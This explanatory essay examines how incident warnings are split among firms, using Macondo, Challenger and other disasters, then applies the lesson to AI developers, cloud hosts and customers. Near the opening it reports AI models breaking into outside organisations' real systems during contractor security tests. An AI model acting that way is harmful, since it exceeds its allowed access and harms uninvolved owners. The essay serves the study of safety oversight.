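# How Knowledge of AI Incidents Is Divided Among Developers, Contractors, Partners and Cloud Providers

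## How warnings of an accident become divided among companies

Knowledge of a hazard is divided when several organisations hold different signals of it and none holds them all. This happens easily when companies jointly run something dangerous. When BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, 126 people were aboard the rig drilling it. MIT Sloan (2024) counts 79 from the rig's owner, Transocean, only seven from BP, and the rest from other firms, including the cement contractor Halliburton. In 2026, models made by the AI company Anthropic broke into the real computer systems of outside organisations during security tests built by a contractor, Irregular. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that neither company had known the test machines had live internet access, and that the two victims Anthropic had managed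 to contact by then had not noticed the break-ins.

An incident signal, or signal, is any observation suggesting that a harmful event has happened or is becoming likely, such as a failed test, an odd log entry or a customer complaint. Most signals turn out to be false alarms, which is a large part of why people ignore them.

### The companies around an AI model

At Macondo, BP was the operator, the company in overall charge of the hazardous activity. It held the rights to the well and leased the rig and its crew from Transocean. In AI, the closest equivalent to an operator is the developer, the company that trains a model and decides how to test and release it, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

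A developer rarely works alone. A cloud host rents out the computers used to train, test or run a model. An external evaluator is an outside company or public institute that tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Examples include Irregular, a private company, and the UK AI Security Institute, a public body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions the institute's own tests of an Anthropic model. Developers use evaluators partly because a specialist can build test scenarios that the developer would not have built, and partly to get an independent opinion.

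An API customer is a business that uses the developer's model through a software connection (an "application programming interface"), often inside its own product. One example is a bank whose help desk runs on the developer's model. A data vendor supplies or processes data for the developer, such as training examples, human ratings of the model's answers or analytics about how people use it. An investor provides money in return for a share of the company or its profits, and sometimes a seat on the board. Investors do not handle the model, so they mostly learn about it from others.

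One company can fill several of these roles. Amazon, for instance, hosts Anthropic's models and has also invested in Anthropic. But usually each of these companies has a contract only with the developer, so only the developer could combine their signals, provided that the others send them. People with no contract at all, such as the owner of a system that a model has broken into, may have the clearest signal of anyone and not know whom to call.

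### Four ways a warning can fail

After an accident somebody usually remarks that the information was there all along. That remark can describe at least four different failures.

A signal may go *unsent* because its holder wants to hide something or doesn't realize that anyone else needs it. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes how the trader Nick Leeson, working in Singapore, hid his losses from his employer, Barings Bank, while head office in London kept sending him money without knowing what he did with it. The bank collapsed in 1995.

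A signal may be *unread*, meaning that its holder sends it but nobody at the other end takes it in. Two weeks before the Macondo blowout, Transocean posted an advisory to an online platform about a near miss on another of its rigs. The *Chief Counsel's Report* of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found no indication that anyone on the Macondo rig had seen it.

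A signal may be *misread*, meaning that everyone who needs it has it but they draw the wrong conclusion. Film of the space shuttle Columbia's launch in 2003 showed a piece of insulating foam striking the shuttle. Staff made three requests for pictures of the damage, one of them through a manager at the subcontractor United Space Alliance. The mission's managers cancelled all three, partly because the requests had not come through the proper channels and partly because they did not believe that foam could do critical harm. The shuttle broke up on its return, even though the concern had crossed from one organisation to another and reached people with the power to act on it.

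Finally, signals may be *unmatched*, meaning that several parties each hold a piece of the same event without knowing that it is the same event. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to colleagues about a possible effort by Bin Laden to send students to the United States for flight training. The next month the bureau's Minneapolis office detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whom it suspected of involvement in a hijacking plot. Choo instead classifies the case as a blind spot, because American intelligence expected an attack overseas. The two explanations are compatible, since people seldom compare two reports unless they already suspect a connection.

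Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A legal duty to report addresses unsent signals, but it may leave more signals unread, since an important report is easier to miss among many others. Misread signals need a reader with different assumptions or better expertise. Unmatched signals need someone who receives reports from all parties, with enough detail (times, network addresses, account names) to see that two reports describe the same event.

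The labels apply to signals rather than to whole accidents, so one accident can involve several labels. Leeson's losses were an unsent signal. But in mid-1994 an internal audit had objected that he controlled both the trading and the back office meant to check it. Top executives saw the audit report but discounted it, which counts as misreading in a broad sense, and by February 1995 nobody had separated the two jobs. None of the four labels fits a manager who fully understands a danger and decides to gamble, and sharing more information would not obviously help in that case.

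### Turner's incubation and Vaughan's structural secrecy

The idea that disasters follow a long history of scattered warnings comes mostly from the British sociologist Barry Turner. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), Turner studied the public inquiries into three disasters. His 1978 book, *Man-Made Disasters*, drew on more material, which Choo puts at 84 British accident reports from an eleven-year period. The material included the reports on Aberfan, where a colliery waste tip slid onto a Welsh village, and on the fire at the Summerland leisure centre.

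Turner described disasters as a sequence of stages, which the 2023 retrospective *Barry Turner* reproduces. At first, people share beliefs about the hazards they face and take precautions based on those beliefs. During the incubation period that follows, events that contradict the beliefs accumulate, but nobody notices them or understands what they mean. A precipitating event then exposes the gap in the defences, and harm follows immediately. After the rescue and the inquiry, people revise their beliefs. On this account, the last mistake before a disaster matters less than it appears to, because so much had already gone wrong.

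Turner called what happens to information in the meantime "variable disjunction of information". *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation* (Howd, 2018) quotes his definition, in which several parties handling a complex problem are "unable to obtain precisely the same information about that problem", so each forms its own interpretation of it. Turner expected this where a problem has vague goals and no established routine for solving it. That seems right, because a routine specifies what to pass on and to whom. Without one, each party passes on what seems relevant to it, which depends on the information it already has.

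Turner thought communication was only part of the problem. He listed the disregard of outsiders' complaints among the reasons warnings go unnoticed, and pointed out that powerful groups can decide what counts as a hazard. Among companies, the powerful party is often the one that pays. Turner also observed that organisations achieve a minimum of coordination by persuading their decision-makers to "all neglect the same kinds of consideration". If so, companies that learn to work together smoothly may send each other more signals but become worse at interpreting them.

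The sociologist Charles Perrow, in a passage the retrospective quotes, raised a serious objection to this type of evidence. Accident investigations look only at systems that failed, never at those with the same characteristics that did not. Many wells that never blew out must also have had contractors who knew different things. An inquiry can therefore show that knowledge was divided before an accident without showing that the division made the accident more likely. Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight.

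Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, took up Turner's question of who knew what before a disaster and applied it to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she used the term "structural secrecy", which does not require anyone to be hiding anything. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, the division of labour, the segmenting of information and the barriers between work groups and up the hierarchy systematically prevented anyone from assembling the whole picture. For instance, specialists who know their own component in detail send a shorter account to the level above, where people have less time and less expertise, and those people send an even shorter one to the next level. Each step is ordinary good practice, but the people who make the decision receive a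 conclusion without most of the doubts that came with it.

Structural secrecy was only part of Vaughan's explanation. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals, called O-rings, in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time the shuttle came back safely, engineers and managers reclassified the erosion as acceptable, a process that Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. She wrote that structural secrecy and the pressures of production "caused the work group culture to persist" (quoted by a reader in Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*). The group closest to the seals had come to accept a mistaken view, and the way NASA divided its work helped keep that view in place.

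The Challenger accident happened even though engineers shared a warning in the last hours before the launch. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, that their own managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and that the shuttle lifted off at 36°F. The people who received the warning misread it because years of accepting erosion had already shaped their judgement.

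Vaughan studied one agency and its contractors, where a chain of command could in principle have demanded all the information. Separate companies often have no common superior. They also have confidentiality clauses, competitors and lawyers, which add deliberate secrecy to the structural secrecy she described. Her argument should therefore hold more strongly between firms than within one, though the Challenger case alone cannot show that it does.

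### What pooling the signals is worth

A small calculation shows how much can depend on bringing signals together. The numbers are invented.

Suppose that 1% of jobs are dangerous and that three firms work on each job. Each firm has an 80% chance of seeing a warning signal if the job is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is safe. A signal is therefore four times as likely when the job is dangerous. The rule is to stop work once the probability of danger reaches 10%.

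Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. The odds of danger start at 1 to 99. One signal multiplies them by four, giving 4 to 99, or a probability of 4/103 (about 3.9%). A firm that knows only of its own signal will carry on, which is correct under the agreed rule. If all three firms have a signal and the signals are independent, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 99, or a probability of 64/163 (about 39%), and the firms would stop at once if they shared what they knew.

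If 100 of 10,000 jobs are dangerous, all three firms see a signal on about 51 of the dangerous jobs and about 79 of the 9,900 safe ones. A group that pools its signals therefore stops about 130 jobs, 39% of which are dangerous. It still misses 49 dangerous jobs, because when one of the three firms reports no signal, the probability that a job is dangerous falls to 3.9%.

If each firm were more cautious and stopped at, say, 3%, any single signal would halt the work. The firms would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous jobs, but they would also halt about 4,800 safe ones, nearly half of the total. No industry seems likely to keep to that for long. Pooling signals also prevents false alarms, because a firm with a signal can lower its estimate from 3.9% to about 0.25% when it learns that the other two have seen nothing.

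This assumes that the signals are independent, and often they will not be. Three firms may be reading the same faulty gauge or repeating the same engineer's opinion. Suppose there is some chance that all three signals come from one source, in which case either every firm sees a signal or none does. Otherwise, the signals are independent as before.

| Chance that the three signals share one source | Probability of danger after three signals |
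|---|---|
| 0% | 39% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 25% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 6.0% |
| 100% | 3.9% |

The gain from pooling warnings shrinks quickly as a shared source becomes more likely. If there is a one-in-four chance that the signals share a source, three signals no longer reach the 10% mark and the work continues. If they certainly share a source, three signals provide no more evidence than one. Companies that pool their warnings therefore also need to tell each other where each warning came from.

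## What investigators, courts and regulators made of divided knowledge at Macondo, 2010 to 2017

On 20 April 2010 the cement at the bottom of the Macondo well failed to hold back oil and gas, and people on the rig misread a pressure test that should have revealed the leak. The blowout that followed killed eleven people. BP's investigators, a presidential commission, a federal court and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents but cannot punish anyone, all tried to explain it. They agreed on most of what had happened on the rig, but disagreed about how much had depended on information that one company had and another lacked, and about whose job it was to pass that information on or ask for it.

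### Competing explanations

BP published its account first, in September 2010. An internal team led by Mark Bly described a chain of mechanical failures, engineering decisions and human misjudgements involving several companies. Transocean responded by blaming BP's well design. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), Halliburton later argued at trial that BP's decisions had spoiled the cement job at the bottom of the well. Halliburton also argued that cement jobs often fail and crews can repair them, so BP could still have prevented the blowout by reading the final pressure test correctly.

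Fred Bartlit, chief counsel to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, and his team traced all the technical failures to bad management. Bartlit rejected the idea that the failures were unrelated and had happened to coincide. Poor communication was only one of the seven kinds of bad management his team listed. The others included confused leadership after a reorganisation at BP, late procedures and weak oversight of contractors.

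Much of the poor communication that Bartlit described took place inside BP. Its onshore engineers knew that the cement job was unusually delicate, because they had chosen to pump a small volume of cement slowly and to use fewer centralizers (the devices that keep the steel pipe in the middle of the hole) than Halliburton's model called for. They did not stress these risks to the people who would test and watch the well, including BP's own representatives on the rig and staff from Transocean and Halliburton. Requiring contractors to inform the operator would not have solved this problem.

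Bartlit held that BP had the main responsibility for getting information to the right people, since the operator designs the well and can best see how one decision affects another. But he also criticised the contractors for deferring to BP too readily. Halliburton's engineer Jesse Gagliano said he had not suggested a particular check on the finished cement because he "was never asked". Halliburton argued elsewhere that its job was to carry out the operator's instructions. Bartlit answered that a contractor that leaves every decision to the operator should give the operator all the information needed to decide. That is hard to dispute. Halliburton had not given BP all its laboratory results on the cement, which is difficult to defend even on Halliburton's own view of its role.

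Transocean told Bartlit's team that its driller and his supervisor were merely "tradesmen" who were not competent to interpret the pressure test. The team found this hard to believe, because the test shows whether a well is leaking, and watching for leaks was the crew's speciality.

None of the investigators had all the relevant information. Halliburton declined to give Bartlit's team its management documents. Transocean did not cooperate with the Chemical Safety Board, and the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reported that the Justice Department was suing the company to enforce the Board's subpoenas.

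### How much the missing information mattered

The pressure test, the most important signal of the day, is the best evidence that missing information was not the main problem. Transocean's crew and BP's well site leaders, its senior representatives on the rig, all knew that the drill pipe pressure was 1,400 pounds per square inch when it should have been zero. Both groups misread the result and accepted an explanation that no witness at the trial could support. Judge Carl Barbier of the District Court found that a correct interpretation would have averted the blowout.

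One useful piece of information did fail to reach Transocean's crew that evening. At 8:52 p.m., about an hour after BP had declared the test a success, well site leader Don Vidrine called Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston. According to BP investigators' notes from a later interview, Hafle said he told Vidrine that a properly arranged test could not show pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line, a second pipe running from the rig to the blowout preventer, the set of valves on the seabed that could seal the well. Barbier found no evidence that Vidrine mentioned the call to Transocean's crew. The crew could have closed the well in the 36 minutes between the end of the call at 9:02 and about 9:38, when oil and gas got past the blowout preventer, but at 9:14 Vidrine ordered it to resume pumping.

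BP's investigators left this call out of their published report and wrote that they had found no evidence that anyone on the rig had consulted an outsider about the pressure. Bly testified that the call came too late to matter because BP had already accepted the test. Barbier called the published statement "patently false" and inferred that the investigators had wanted to spare BP further blame.

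The omission may have affected what others learned from the accident. In its 2011 report, Bartlit's team thought the well site leaders had never raised the pressure problem with anyone onshore. It concluded that events would probably have gone differently if they had explained their reasoning to a senior manager, and it wanted companies to require a call to shore after every such test. It now appears that there was a call, that an expert noticed the contradiction, and that work continued anyway. A required call might still have gone better. Hafle told the investigators that he lacked the full context and was unsure which of two tests Vidrine meant, and a fixed procedure could have made them go through the readings together.

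The undisclosed cement tests are harder to assess. The District Court found that Halliburton had not given BP all its laboratory results and that the cement was unstable, but that the instability did not cause the blowout. In Barbier's view, the steel pipe had broken near the bottom, so the cement went to the wrong place and would have failed however good it was. Bartlit's team was less certain why the cement failed and counted its poor design among the likely reasons. If Barbier was right, full disclosure would not have produced a sound seal, but it could have made people more suspicious of the 1,400 reading. Failed laboratory results would have added to several known cement risks that Barbier said should have made BP more careful during the test.

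### What the bridging document left out

When two companies work on one rig, each brings its own safety rules, and an agreement called a bridging document reconciles them. BP and Transocean had agreed that Transocean's rules would govern drilling on the Deepwater Horizon, with BP's additions set out in a bridging document. A Transocean safety manager explained in testimony that "we can't run both systems onboard one vessel."

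The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes the result as five pages long, with a central table of six subjects: protection from falls, protective equipment, travel, general safe work practices, incident reporting and diving. The Board's preliminary findings, *At the time of 2010 Gulf blowout, Transocean, BP, industry associations*, had classed all six as personal safety, meaning the prevention of injuries to individual workers. The final report makes a partial exception for incident reporting, which could also cover process safety, the prevention of explosions and large releases.

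The document did not deal with controlling the well, and it did not mention the written instructions each company used to plan risky operations or any other measure against a major accident. Its four recorded updates covered matters such as scaffolding, electrical safety and a change in who looked after the document. It also provided for a joint safety team to meet every quarter and resolve gaps between the companies, but it set no date for forming the team and gave it no goals for well operations.

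Even the bridging document's section on incident reporting was narrow. Transocean was to lead the investigation of serious incidents, with BP's support, within 30 days. The incidents listed were mostly injuries, apart from a category for events with high potential for harm. On 8 March 2010, oil or gas flowed into the Macondo well for about half an hour before the crew noticed, but nobody was hurt. BP's rules required an entry in its incident system, but the BP manager responsible for the rig did not know this, and nobody made one. BP's engineers studied the event and exchanged mainly technical lessons by email, but the Chemical Safety Board found that neither company's investigation dealt with the crew's slow response. If the bridging document had named this type of event and specified who would investigate it and who would receive the findings, the missing report would have been easier to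 spot.

BP had considered a much more thorough arrangement. In May 2008 a presentation to its drilling managers in the Gulf proposed reviewing hazards with contractors and recording which company would maintain each safeguard, but the Board found little evidence that BP followed this up. BP also had a procedure for studying major accident risks jointly with contractors. BP put the Deepwater Horizon in its high-risk category but never carried out the study on that rig or any other contracted rig, although contracted rigs accounted for most of its blowout risk.

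Through a joint study, BP could have seen a 2009 report in which Transocean said its "biggest concern" was gas rising through the riser, the pipe between the seabed and the rig, and throwing drilling fluid out at the top. Transocean had recorded six such events in the previous year. It recommended treating every positive sign of an inflow as real and closing the well quickly, but its crew failed to do this in April 2010.

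By February 2010 BP knew the problem went beyond one rig. A team it had asked to examine the bridging documents on its contracted rigs reported that most were outdated or poorly understood. BP had also added some requirements on major accidents to the Deepwater Horizon's contract, but they were not due to take effect until that September.

This evidence establishes that the two companies had no agreed way to combine what they knew about blowouts, but not that a better bridging document would have prevented this one. North Sea regulators audited eleven rigs in 2012 and 2013, none of which had blown out, and found that the bridging documents were of uneven quality and that the people they affected had not checked them properly. Perrow's objection to learning only from disasters applies here too, since a weakness this common cannot by itself explain a rare accident. A bridging document also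 does not help people who misread a gauge they can both see, unless it specifies who may declare a test successful and by what standard.

### How the court divided the fault

In September 2014, after a trial without a jury, Barbier divided the fault for the blowout among the three companies. He found BP reckless and the other two negligent.

| Company | Share of fault | Main failures | What limited its share |
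|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 67% | Risky decisions before the test; misreading the test; not repeating it after the call to Houston | Nothing comparable |
| Transocean | 30% | Misreading the test; missing a later warning; closing the well too late; poor maintenance of the blowout preventer | BP contributed to most of these failures, and the crew had little time |
| Halliburton | 3% | Missing one of the later warnings | Its cement failures did not cause the blowout |

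In the District Court, Barbier set these shares by weighing how serious each failure was and what part it had played, not by counting errors. BP had more time to consider its choices, whereas Transocean's crew had to respond within minutes to a situation BP had largely created.

Much of Barbier's reasoning concerned who should have told or asked whom. Hafle had claimed not to know which test Vidrine was describing. Barbier answered that Hafle could have asked, or looked at the well data on his own computer. Vidrine had approved the test himself and needed no further context. Transocean's crew had the authority to stop work and shared the blame for misreading the test, but Barbier assigned Transocean less fault, "most importantly" because the crew had not heard Hafle's comment, which BP had not passed on.

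He was less lenient with BP over the cement. Halliburton had been slow with its tests and should have voiced concern. But BP, which had requested the results, pumped the cement knowing that it had none for that exact mixture. One earlier result it had received was at best inconclusive. Barbier wrote that Halliburton's conduct "does not excuse BP's actions". This seems a sensible way to treat divided knowledge, because a company that knows it is missing a safety test result has a reason to stop, even if another company is at fault for not supplying it.

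Halliburton's 3% came from a different job. Its mudloggers, technicians who monitored data from the well, backed up the monitoring by Transocean's crew and had to report anything odd to them. Barbier found that both the mudlogger on duty and the crew should have noticed a rise in pressure between 9:08 and 9:14 p.m. After that, the crew began sending fluid overboard by a route that bypassed Halliburton's flow sensor but not Transocean's. The mudlogger had no access to Transocean's data system, so the crew could see flow readings that the mudlogger could not. BP's well site leaders could see both systems.

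The percentages do not measure who withheld the most. Barbier called Halliburton's conduct over the cement "egregious" but gave it no weight in dividing fault, because in his view the unstable cement did not cause the blowout. A company that conceals a dangerous test result may therefore escape this kind of liability if something else causes the accident. Courts have to apportion damages by cause, but this makes lawsuits after accidents an unreliable way to enforce disclosure. A duty to disclose test results would need its own penalty that applied whether or not an accident followed.

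### The destroyed simulations

Halliburton also pleaded guilty to destroying evidence after the blowout. In May 2010 a manager had an employee run computer simulations of the Macondo cement job, comparing the six centralizers BP had used with the 21 Halliburton had recommended. The results showed little difference, which undermined Halliburton's argument that BP's choice had ruined the job. The employee was told to delete the results and did so. In June a second employee ran the simulations again, got similar results, and was also told to delete them. Experts could not recover the files.

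In September 2013, Halliburton pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour count of destroying evidence. It received three years' probation and the maximum fine of $200,000, and it separately gave $55 million to a conservation foundation. The simulations were run only after the blowout, so they could not have prevented it, but they bore directly on what other companies should learn from it. If nobody had challenged Halliburton's argument, drillers might have put too much effort into fitting more centralizers.

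Less extreme forms of secrecy are lawful and probably matter more. A consultant quoted by the Chemical Safety Board said that companies put documents under attorney-client privilege because they fear punishment by the regulator, and that sharing becomes very difficult once lawyers are involved. Technical findings about Macondo appeared within a year, but much of the evidence about organisation and human judgement came out only when the federal court posted documents and testimony online, almost three years after the accident. Litigation delayed its release, but also forced companies to produce documents they would probably never have volunteered.

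### The co-owners who could watch the well

BP owned 65% of the Macondo lease. Anadarko, an American oil company, owned 25%, and MOEX Offshore, a subsidiary of Japan's Mitsui group, owned 10%. Both partners could follow the well's data from shore in real time. However, their agreement with BP put BP in charge of operations and did not assign the partners to monitor the well for safety.

Their access therefore added less protection than it might seem to. An engineer at Anadarko who saw a strange pressure reading would not necessarily have known what the crew was doing at that moment. BP's own staff in Houston had a similar difficulty. Bartlit reported that BP had a room with live displays for Macondo but no policy requiring anyone to watch them. BP's explanation, he said, was that the data are hard to interpret without knowing what is happening on the rig. He thought that companies could overcome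 this problem. Besides access to the data, that would take someone assigned to watch it, an up-to-date account of the work and a direct line to the driller.

The partners still paid large sums. In 2011 MOEX settled with BP for about $1.07 billion. Anadarko, which had publicly accused BP of recklessness and refused to pay its share of the costs, settled for $4 billion the same year. In 2012 MOEX agreed to pay a further $90 million to settle claims by the federal government and several states. Barbier dismissed negligence claims against the two companies, neither of which had controlled the drilling, but in 2015 he ordered Anadarko to pay a civil penalty of $159.5 million, or about $50 for each of the 3.19 million barrels he had found were spilled.

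Anadarko owed the penalty because it was a part-owner, regardless of what its staff had seen on their screens. This kind of liability gives an investor a strong reason to care about safety but much less reason to watch the data closely, because an investor that notices a danger and stays silent may be worse off in court than one that never looked. Requiring partners to pass on any warning they see would be fairer if the law also protected those that report in good faith.

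### New rules and what they changed

The federal government issued its first rule on Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) in October 2010. The rule required offshore operators to run a documented safety programme and to agree on safety practices with each contractor before work began. A 2013 revision gave everyone on site, including contractors' staff, the authority to stop dangerous work. It also required operators to make clear who had the final say and to give workers a way to report unsafe conditions.

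These changes addressed some of the confusion seen at Macondo, but Transocean's crew already had stop-work authority there. They did not use it because they believed the well was safe.

SEMS also did little to spread lessons between companies. The Chemical Safety Board pointed out that only operators had to investigate incidents, and that they had to share their conclusions only with similar facilities and appropriate staff within their own organisation. Nothing explicitly required them to examine how they and their contractors had worked together, or to consider incidents at other companies. In November 2013 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published guidance on what an operator and a drilling contractor should tell each other about a well. The Board considered it an improvement on the Macondo bridging document, but companies did not have to follow it.

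The rule did not bind contractors directly either. Before Macondo the regulator had rarely, if ever, cited them. Afterwards it cited Transocean and Halliburton and asserted that it could cite other contractors too. Its legal basis for doing so depended on the rule. In 2014 Barbier found that the rule on keeping wells under control covered contractors and that Transocean had broken it, but that some of the broader safety rules BP had broken did not cover contractors.

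In 2012, an explosion on an oil platform in the Gulf killed three workers, and prosecutors charged several contractors and individuals with breaking offshore safety regulations. The regulations were addressed to "you", defined as the leaseholder, the operator and certain similar parties. In *United States v. Moss* (2017), the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the dismissal of those charges because the definition did not include contractors. The ruling concerned criminal liability under that definition, so it did not free contractors from rules that name them expressly. But a regulator who wanted a contractor to report something could not safely rely on a general duty written for operators, and would have to name contractors in the rule or make the operator impose the duty by contract.

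SafeOCS, a confidential reporting system, began taking reports of near misses in 2015. These reports were voluntary, which avoided the question of who was bound to make them. The offshore regulator sponsors the system, but a separate federal statistics agency collects the reports, and the law restricts their use against those who submit them. These protections address the fear of punishment that the Board's consultant described. A later rule added mandatory reports of failures in certain well equipment. Because many companies report to one place, analysts can look for patterns that no single company would see. But the system publishes combined findings rather than individual reports, so it is better suited to learning slowly about recurring faults than to urgently warning a particular rig.

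There is little evidence that these reforms improved sharing between companies. ISHN's *CSB offshore risk management regulatory oversight still inadequate in Gulf* (2016) quoted the Board's draft conclusion that "a culture of minimal regulatory compliance continues to exist" in the Gulf. That conclusion covers the industry as a whole, and the Board based its criticism largely on what rules and company documents required. It did not measure how often one company's warning reached another before and after 2010. The number of reports sent to SafeOCS would not show whether sharing improved either, because a rise could mean more openness or more accidents. Researchers could measure sharing better by tracking individual warnings from the company that first noticed a problem to the crews on other companies' rigs, and recording whether those crews changed what they did.

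## What each company around an AI model could see, 2022 to 2025

At Macondo, BP's well site leaders could see both Transocean's and Halliburton's data. No company around an AI model has such a complete view. The developer comes closest, but it cannot see inside its suppliers' systems, and some customers insist that it keep no record of how they use the model. How much the other companies could tell the developer depends on what they can observe, what their contracts allow or require, and what they would lose by speaking. Public evidence is much better on what these companies can observe than on their contracts, most of which are private.

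### Cloud hosts

A cloud host knows who rents its computers and how heavily they are used, but usually not what they are used for. Heim, Fist and colleagues established this in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) from hosts' privacy policies and conversations with the companies, including six interviews with large and small providers. Hosts collect customers' names, payment details and the network addresses they log in from. For billing, they record which hardware each customer used and for how long. They also monitor power use and the traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip is. They deliberately design their services so that they normally cannot keep or inspect a customer's code, training data or training settings.

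Some of these records are harder to fake than others. A customer can give a false name or disguise its location, but it can hardly falsify its hours of hardware use, because the host meters them. It can also disguise the type of job it is running, but doing so will probably slow the job down.

A host can probably recognise a very large training run from such records. Heim and colleagues expected such a run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of specialised chips, keep them steadily busy and exchange little data with outside networks. In earlier research that they cite, software identified different types of AI job with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than those in a commercial data centre. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each alarm goes to a regulator.

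Suppose, for example, that 10 of a host's 10,000 jobs are large training runs, and that the software misses 5% of large training runs and wrongly flags 5% of other jobs. It will flag nine or ten of the training runs along with about 500 other jobs, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be correct. Heim and colleagues suggest looking first only at customers with enough hardware to train a leading model. If that leaves 50 jobs, including the same ten training runs, the software will wrongly flag about two, and more than 80% of its flags will be correct.

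A host can recognise a large job more easily than a dangerous one. If a test machine that should have been isolated began contacting outside addresses, the host's network records might contain a trace of it, judging from the kinds of data hosts hold. But the host would recognise the problem only if the customer had told it that the machine was meant to be isolated. When a developer rents from several hosts, each sees only part of the developer's activity, which is one reason Heim and colleagues wanted hosts to report in a standard form, so that somebody could combine the reports.

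Hosts and customers explicitly divide responsibility for security. The host protects the buildings, hardware and network, while the customer decides who may log in and protects its own data. This arrangement is closer to the plan BP considered in 2008, which would have recorded which company maintained each safeguard, than to the bridging document BP actually had. But assigning safeguards does not oblige either side to tell the other about a suspicion.

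Hosts already share some customer records with other companies, to prevent fraud and check credit, and with governments that make enforceable requests. Heim and colleagues wanted the law to require hosts to check what their largest customers declared and refer suspicious cases to regulators. They argued that governments otherwise relied too much on what AI companies reported about themselves. Their main example was a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

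A host that reports a customer may lose one of its few very large accounts. It may also own part of that customer, as Microsoft does with OpenAI and Amazon and Google do with Anthropic. Ownership gives a host more reason to want the model to be safe, but also a financial reason to keep bad news private.

Heim and colleagues largely set aside services that sell access to a ready-made model. In these services, the host runs the model for its customers, and the text passes through the host's software. In a statement to the British government before its AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described filters that check prompts and answers in its Azure OpenAI service for harmful content. It had also turned such filters on by default for Meta's Llama 2. The host may therefore receive signals that the developer does not. If Microsoft's filters blocked the same dangerous answer from Llama 2 a thousand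 times, Meta would presumably find out only if Microsoft or a customer told it.

### Business customers

An API customer can see what users of its product asked the model and how the model answered. It often also learns what happened next, which the developer usually does not. For example, a bank that runs its help desk on a model will hear from an account holder who followed the model's bad advice. But the bank cannot tell whether other businesses have had the same problem, and it may not know whether the model or its own software caused it.

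Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in 100,000 conversations, and that 200 businesses each have 5,000 conversations a month with it. That makes about ten harmful answers in a million conversations each month. There is nearly a four in five chance that no business will see more than one. Each affected business would then have a single strange case, which it could reasonably blame on its own software or an unusual user, and only the developer could see all ten.

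To do that, the developer needs either reports from its customers or its own logs. Developers commonly keep prompts and answers for a limited time to investigate abuse. But under zero-data-retention terms, the developer agrees not to keep the prompt or answer after processing a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, since a record the developer does not have cannot leak from it or turn up in a lawsuit against it.

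If businesses with half the traffic had such terms, the developer's logs would contain about five of the ten harmful answers. To investigate a customer's report of one of the other five, the developer would need the customer's copy, if the customer had kept one and was willing to share it. The developer can still run automatic checks while it processes a request and, depending on the terms, keep a count of the alarms. These checks find only the types of harm that somebody thought of in advance, and a developer that learns of a new type in June cannot search these customers' conversations from May for it.

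Information moves more easily towards customers than away from them. Microsoft publishes notes on the known limitations of the models in its Azure OpenAI service, building on OpenAI's own documents, so customers can at least recognise a known fault. A customer that reports a new fault may have to disclose its users' private data and creates a written record that its product did harm, while much of the benefit goes to the developer's other customers. Businesses therefore probably report too little even when they have nothing to hide, although this is an inference from their incentives, not a measurement. A contract that requires customers to report misuse of their accounts might not cover harmful answers to honest questions, so a developer that also wants reports of such answers should ask for them.

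### Microsoft's test in India

By 2022 Microsoft had several of these roles. It had invested in OpenAI, ran the computers on which OpenAI developed its models, and was building those models into its search engine, Bing. It therefore had more opportunities than almost any other partner to learn what a developer knew and to tell the developer what it had seen.

The two companies also had a formal way to combine their knowledge. Microsoft wrote in its 2023 statement that they had set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later used in another product. For each review, their teams documented the risks they had found and what they had done about them. As described, this process dealt with major hazards far better than the bridging document on the Deepwater Horizon did.

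Microsoft nevertheless tested GPT-4 in India before its release without the joint board's approval, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception and toxicity*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report. An independent member of OpenAI's own board of directors heard about the test from an employee, after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Journal's reporter Keach Hagey, gives a similar account. Both versions appear to come from Hagey's reporting, so they should count as one source. Microsoft's statement lists GPT-4 among the models the joint board reviewed, but that review could have come after the test.

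In winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

The directors could have corrected Altman's statement immediately if the joint board had sent its decisions straight to them. The India test would have been harder to catch because nobody had submitted it for review, so it would not have appeared among those decisions. To find it, someone would have had to compare the list of approvals with a list of the tests that were running. Microsoft, which had skipped the review, was best placed to supply the second list.

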